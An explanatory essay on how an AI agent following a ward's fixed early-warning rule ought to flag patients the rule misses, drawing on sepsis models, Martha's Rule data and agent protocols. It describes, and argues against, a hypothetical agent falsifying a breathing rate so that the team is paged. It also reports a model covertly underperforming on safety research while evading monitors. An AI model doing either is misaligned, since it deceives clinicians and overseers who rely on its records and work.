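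COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, compares each patient with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the patient resembles neither group, the model returns "indeterminate" instead of a prediction. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) reports tests on six groups of patients, totalling 515,720 people. The model's AUROC was 0.925 to 0.953 in intensive care and 0.938 to 0.945 in emergency departments. Across more than 6 million predictions, it returned "indeterminate" for about 20% of those for patients without sepsis and 8% of those for patients with it.

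The hospital then has to decide what to do with the label. COMPOSER's designers used it to reduce false alarms, and it does this well because strange readings often come from faulty or missing data. But the 8% are times when a patient had sepsis and the model made no prediction. If the ward agent treats "indeterminate" as "no alarm", it won't alert staff to those patients. If it sends someone to look every time, staff will have to check about a fifth of all readings.

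*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared outcomes for 6,217 patients with sepsis treated before or after two emergency departments in San Diego adopted COMPOSER. The share of patients who died in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative fall of 17%. The study was not randomised, and it can't separate the effect of the indeterminate label from the effect of the predictions.

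Conformal prediction would probably not have helped the man on the ward. It measures how unusual a case is using only the model's inputs. His seven readings were ordinary for someone recovering from surgery, and the unusual facts about him were in the notes.

### Reading the notes

COMPOSER-LLM adds a language model to COMPOSER. When COMPOSER is very uncertain about a patient, the language model searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system for early sepsis prediction*, evaluated the combination on 2,500 hospital visits. It caught 72.1% of sepsis cases, and 47.1% of its alarms were false, compared with at least 74% of the Epic model's alarms at every site described earlier. The patients and methods differed, so this comparison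 is only rough. COMPOSER-LLM raised 0.0087 false alarms per patient-hour, which would be about six a day for 30 patients.

The researchers reviewed the charts and found that 62% of the false alarms were for patients with a bacterial infection. Those patients did not have sepsis, but many of them probably needed a doctor anyway.

The system uses the notes mainly to avoid false alarms over conditions that mimic sepsis. The ward agent instead needs to search them for reasons to call when the score is low. That search is also safer, just as sending extra pages is safer than cancelling them.

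Notes can mislead a careless reader. "Legs not mottled" includes the word "mottled", and a doctor may have copied yesterday's description into today's entry. The agent should therefore quote the entry in its flag and give the time it was written and the writer's role, so that whoever receives the flag can check it quickly.

### Cases that no rule covers

*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an agent that organises university seminars and has a detector for edge cases. In one example, a student called Lee has given the agent a list of policies for inviting speakers. A professor asks to present over Zoom, and none of the policies mentions remote talks. The agent stops and asks Lee whether to confirm Zoom or insist on a visit. He answers "Zoom is allowed", and the agent stores this as a new policy so it won't have to ask if another speaker makes the same request.

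In a two-day laboratory study, ten people became more comfortable with leaving work to the system, but they still wanted control at points of uncertainty, including when it flagged an edge case. The group was very small, and the task involved seminar invitations, where mistakes do little harm.

The detector looks for situations that the policies don't cover. The ward's rule covers every situation, because it tells the agent to do nothing for any total below 5. The detector would therefore find a policy that applied to the man and flag nothing. It would have worked better if the hospital had written only "page at 5" and given no instruction for lower totals.

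Storing the answer as a rule is also riskier in a hospital. Lee owns the seminar's policies, so he can change them. A nurse who tells the agent to ignore one patient's low oxygen reading is deciding about that patient, and has no authority to change the rule for everyone else. Choi and colleagues' agents also sometimes generalized too broadly from one correction, as described earlier.

### When a flag is worth sending

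Let *q* be the probability that the rule is wrong in this case, *H* the harm that a correction could still avoid, *r* the chance that a reviewer makes the correction in time, and *C* the cost of the review. If the agent stays silent, the expected harm is *qH*. If it sends a flag, the expected harm falls to *q*(1 − *r*)*H*, but the hospital pays *C*. Flagging is better when

*q*(1 − *r*)*H* + *C* < *qH*, which simplifies to *q* × *H* × *r* > *C*

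Suppose a false call to the response team takes an hour of staff time and a missed patient is as bad as nine false calls, so *H* is nine hours. Suppose also that a review takes 15 minutes and the reviewer corrects 80% of the misfits in time. A flag is then worthwhile if *q* is greater than 0.25 ÷ (9 × 0.8), or about 3.5%. In the earlier group of 1,000 patients with scores just below the trigger, those with mottled skin had a 20% risk of sepsis and the others had a 2% risk. The agent should therefore flag only the patients with mottled skin.

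That threshold is lower than the 10% at which calling the whole team becomes worthwhile, because a short review is less of a burden than a call. The threshold also depends a lot on who receives the flag. If the agent sends it to an inbox that somebody reads in time on only one night in ten, *q* has to exceed 28%, and a flag about a patient with mottled skin isn't worth sending. The agent should then find a recipient who is more likely to read it in time.

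The agent's estimate of *q* also needs checking. If it assigns a 20% probability to each of 100 flags, about 20 should turn out to be right.

Most flags will be false, like most sepsis alarms. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases, 10 of which are misfits. It catches 80% of the misfits and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 cases, which produces 8 true flags and about 50 false ones. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each takes about 14 staff hours. The table compares this agent with two others. Net benefit is nine hours for each misfit the reviewer corrects, minus the time spent on reviews.

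| Misfits caught | Wrongly flagged | True flags | False flags | Review time | Flags that are correct | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 8 | 50 | 14 hours | 14% | 43 hours |
| 80% | 1% | 8 | 10 | 4.5 hours | 45% | 53 hours |
| 60% | 1% | 6 | 10 | 4 hours | 38% | 39 hours |

Cutting false flags from 5% to 1% saves about ten hours without losing any true flags. But detectors that raise fewer false flags usually also miss more real misfits, as in the last row. There, the two extra misses do more harm than the saved time is worth, so the hospital would be better off with the agent that raises more false flags, provided its staff keep reading the flags with equal care.

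### Flags from patients, families and staff

England already runs a large system, Martha's Rule, for flagging patients whom the usual process has missed. It is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in 2021 at age 13 after her parents' worries went unheeded. Patients, families and staff can ask a different team for a rapid review if they think someone is getting worse and nobody is responding. Staff should also ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse.

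NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) counts 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026.

| Who called | Calls | Calls about acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |
| Total | 13,481 | 32% |

Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 574 led to a transfer, for example to intensive care or a specialist ward, and 1,930 led to another change in treatment. More than a third of the other calls raised a different clinical concern, such as a delayed test or a problem with medicines, and a similar number were about poor communication.

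Since June 2025, hospitals have also recorded whether the patient's early warning score would have triggered a review without the call. Staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about deterioration, and 81% of those scores would not have triggered a review. Yet 69% of those low-scoring patients were then transferred or had their treatment changed. So for hundreds of patients, someone at the bedside noticed a problem that the score did not reflect.

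The 81% figure doesn't measure the share of deteriorating patients that warning scores miss. People make these calls when they think nobody is responding, and staff usually respond to a high score, so patients with high scores are less likely to appear in the data. The figures also don't indicate how many of the patients would have received help a few hours later without a call. NHS England publishes them as management information and urges caution.

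Calls from families have not overwhelmed hospitals so far, despite fears that they would. In March 2026, 216 hospital sites reported 1,180 calls, or between five and six per site for the month. An agent that flagged 58 of every 1,000 sets of observations would send about 230 flags a day in a hospital that records 4,000 sets a day. People filter their own worries before calling, and designers have to build similar restraint into an agent.

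*Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026) announced the extension in June, and *Martha’s Rule to Expand Across England’s A&Es* (Adamou, 2026) reports that every emergency department in England should have the rule by March 2028. According to NHS England (2026), the National Institute for Health and Care Research will fund a national evaluation of outcomes and staffing, which could answer some of the questions that the call counts do not.

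### Four responses to a likely misfit

A flag can accompany different actions. The table lists four, starting with the one that interferes least with the rule.

| Response | What the agent does | When it is suitable | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed and note | Follows the rule and records its doubt | Little harm is likely, or someone can easily undo it | A patient with lung disease reaches 5 points because of an oxygen level that is normal for him. The agent sends the page and notes this |
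| Ask | Puts a question to someone and carries on with other work | The answer can arrive before it matters | The record gives two different weights for a patient, and a dose due at noon depends on the weight |
| Hold | Delays the prescribed action until a person decides | The action is hard to undo and a short wait is safe | The schedule restarts a blood thinner tonight, but a nurse has just recorded black stools |
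| Escalate | Contacts someone with authority at once, and the next person if there is no reply | Waiting is dangerous | The man with mottled legs |

The agent should consider how urgent the problem is when deciding how quickly to reach somebody, and whether an action can be reversed when deciding whether to take it in the meantime. For the woman with the dialysis catheter, the agent should withhold the fluids, which would be hard to remove, while immediately calling a doctor about her low blood pressure.

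Holding would not have helped the man with mottled legs, because his rule already told the agent to do nothing.

A hold also has to stop the action. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that an advisory review can record a rejection while the system can still go ahead. The agent's flag is only a comment if the pharmacy's software releases the blood thinner at eight o'clock anyway.

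An agent that declines to decide should also give its reason. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a standard format for messages between people and agents. In CHAP, an agent can formally abstain from a decision, and the record keeps this separate from a timeout, a crash or plain silence. The agent also gives a category for the abstention, and each of the protocol's three examples suggests a different recipient on a ward:

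| Category | Ward example | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence | Nobody has recorded a temperature since the morning | The patient's nurse |
| Policy conflict | The instruction prescribes no page, but a reference document advises a review for mottled skin | A clinician now, and the rule's owner later |
| Authority boundary | The patient seems to need a scan, which the agent may not order | A doctor |

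The man's case doesn't fit any of these categories well. The agent had enough evidence, its instruction was clear, and the hospital had given it no conflicting document. It could send pages, but not for a total of 4. Shahid and colleagues offer the categories only as examples, so a hospital could add one for a clear rule that seems to give the wrong result.

CHAP is a draft and lists testing in real workplaces as future work. It standardises the record of a decision but lets each organisation choose its own thresholds.

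### When nobody answers

Staff will miss some flags, especially at night. The hospital has to decide beforehand what the agent does when that happens, because waiting indefinitely has the same effect as doing nothing.

In CHAP, an agent can send a short question with a fixed set of answers, a deadline and a default that applies if nobody replies. In one example, an employee asks a company's chatbot whether parental leave covers adoption, which the written policy doesn't make clear. The bot asks the human resources team to choose between "same", "different" and "case by case". If nobody replies in time, it uses "case by case", a sensible default because it neither promises nor refuses the leave.

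Many clinical decisions have no neutral default like that. The hospital should choose the option that does less harm if it turns out to be wrong, which for the man is an unnecessary visit from a doctor. For the blood thinner it is probably a delayed dose, but even a short delay can be dangerous for a patient with a new mechanical heart valve. A clinician should therefore set the default for each kind of order.

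Urgent flags also need a list of people to contact. The agent might message the nurse in charge and the doctor on call together, then page the rapid response team if neither replies within 15 minutes. It should count only a reply as an answer, because someone may open a message without acting on it. If a reviewer replies "no action needed", the agent should record the reviewer's name and reason, and flag the patient again only if something changes.

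### A flag for the man on the ward

The following flag is for an agent that the hospital allows to contact ward staff and to page the team if the staff don't reply.

| | |
|---|---|
| **To** | Nurse in charge and on-call doctor, 02:11 |
| **Patient** | Man, 71, four days after bowel surgery |
| **Rule** | Page the rapid response team at a NEWS2 total of 5 or more, and otherwise do nothing. His total at 02:10 is 4. |
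| **Omitted fact** | Nurse's note, 01:10: legs look mottled, no urine since yesterday evening. NEWS2 counts neither. |
| **Likely consequence** | Possible sepsis with poor circulation. Under the rule, nobody comes, and the next observations are not due until at least 06:10. |
| **Action taken** | Sent this flag. Has not paged the team. |
| **Decision needed** | Please examine him now and decide whether to call the team. Without a reply by 02:26, the agent will page the team. |

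A tired doctor can read this in under half a minute. It keeps the nurse's observation separate from the agent's guess about sepsis, so the doctor can accept one and doubt the other. It also makes clear that no help is on the way yet. A message like "patient may be deteriorating, please review" would leave the doctor to find out why the agent sent it, and she might look at the total of 4 and go back to bed.

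### From one flag to a change in the rule

The doctor who receives the flag can help one patient but can't change the agent's instruction, so the agent also has to send a separate report to the rule's owner when many cases share the same omission.

Such a report has to count all the patients who had the omitted sign, including those for whom it turned out not to matter. Using the earlier figures, it might read: "In three months, 100 patients with totals just below 5 had mottled skin in their notes, and 20 of them had sepsis. Paging for all 100 would have added 80 false alarms, or slightly less than one a day." The owner can then weigh the harm of not paging for the 20 against the work of answering 80 false alarms, and decide.

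The owner can act before reaching 100 patients. Suppose 4 of the first 20 have sepsis. If their risk were the 3.8% average for that score, 4 or more cases would occur less than 1% of the time. The hospital could reasonably change the instruction then and keep counting.

Staff corrections are another source for these reports. Shahid and colleagues suggest that repeated overrides of an agent's decisions may reveal an unclear threshold or a missing rule. Their protocol records whether the person kept the agent's decision but expressed it better, or replaced it. The template needs work if doctors keep rewording the agent's messages, but the rule itself probably needs work if they keep calling the team when the agent did not.

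An organization also has to require someone to respond to each report, which the Robodebt scheme did not do. A hospital could require the rule's owner to accept or reject each report within a set period, such as two weeks, and record the reasons.

### Why the agent should flag openly

An agent could have helped the man without telling anyone that the rule was wrong. For example, it could have recorded his breathing as 25 breaths a minute when it was 22. The extra point would have brought his total to 5, and the team would have come.

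Overstating the patient's breathing rate would have helped him that night but left the hospital worse off. His doctors would believe that he was breathing faster than he was. The rule's owner would see a sick patient with a total of 5 and conclude that the threshold worked. The next time the agent altered a reading, it might be wrong about the patient, and nobody could catch the mistake because nobody would know the agent had made a decision. If the agent flags the problem openly instead, a person can correct the agent as well as the rule.

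Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models gives similar guidance. It compares an operator, its term for a business that deploys the model, to a manager whom an employee trusts, though not unconditionally. Claude should generally follow an operator's instructions without a stated reason if a legitimate business could plausibly have one, and should give them less benefit of the doubt the more harm they could cause. If a course of action seems mistaken, Claude should say so but respect the final decision. It may decline to take part, but it should not do worse work while pretending to do its best.

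The constitution also covers long tasks in which stopping to ask would cause significant delay. Claude should look for ways to ask a person while it keeps working, and should keep its choices easy to reverse. It should be especially ready to pause just before a potentially destructive action. These practices are similar to the "ask" and "hold" responses above.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules above instructions from the developer who builds a product, and the developer's instructions above the user's. Under its 2025 versions, the model should follow instructions without overstepping. If the direction of a conversation seems to conflict with the user's broader goals, the model should briefly mention this and then respect the user's choice.

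Neither document settles the ward case. Both concentrate on the people who give a model instructions or talk to it, and the man did neither. Under the constitution, Claude should also care about the wellbeing of others whom its work affects, which would favour a flag. But the hospital had given its agent only a pager with a threshold, so the agent had no channel for raising such a concern. The documents also describe what developers want, and models don't always comply. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that one of the company's models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this.

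### Too many flags

The noisier agent's net benefit of 43 hours depends on reviewers correcting 80% of the misfits it flags, however many false flags they have to read. Reviewers who find that six flags in seven are false may start to skim them. If they correct only half of the flagged misfits, the net benefit falls to about 22 hours. The agent in the last row of that table, which catches fewer misfits but raises far fewer false flags, is then clearly better at 39 hours. A hospital therefore has to measure how often staff act on true flags, because the agent's best setting depends on it.

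The agent can reduce the burden without making the detector less sensitive by flagging each new fact about a patient once, rather than after every set of observations, and flagging again only when the patient gets worse or a new fact appears. This avoids the main danger of the timed mutes described earlier. Doubts that don't affect anyone's care tonight can go into a weekly summary for the rule's owner.

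The hospital can also test the agent before it interrupts anybody. In CHAP's "shadow" mode, the system records what an agent would have done but does not deliver it. After a month, the hospital could compare the recorded flags with what happened to the patients, including those the agent did not flag. The protocol's suggested test for giving an agent more freedom requires the agent's abstention rate to fall within an expected range. Too high a rate suggests missing information or unclear policies, while too low a rate may mean that the agent is guessing.

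A vendor's incentives can also cause over-escalation. A company with a legal duty to warn can protect itself by flagging everything, since it can show after any accident that it told somebody. The reviewer who received 230 flags that day would take the blame for missing the important one. A contract could discourage excessive flagging by limiting false flags as well as requiring the vendor to report real dangers.

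Some flags will be factually correct but useless because the owner has already considered the problem. If the hospital decides after a proper review that paging for a particular sign isn't worth the extra calls, it should add that decision to the list of accepted misfits, with the reason and a date to revisit it. The agent can then stop flagging that sign when it appears alone, but should still flag it if the patient also has a danger sign that the review did not consider.
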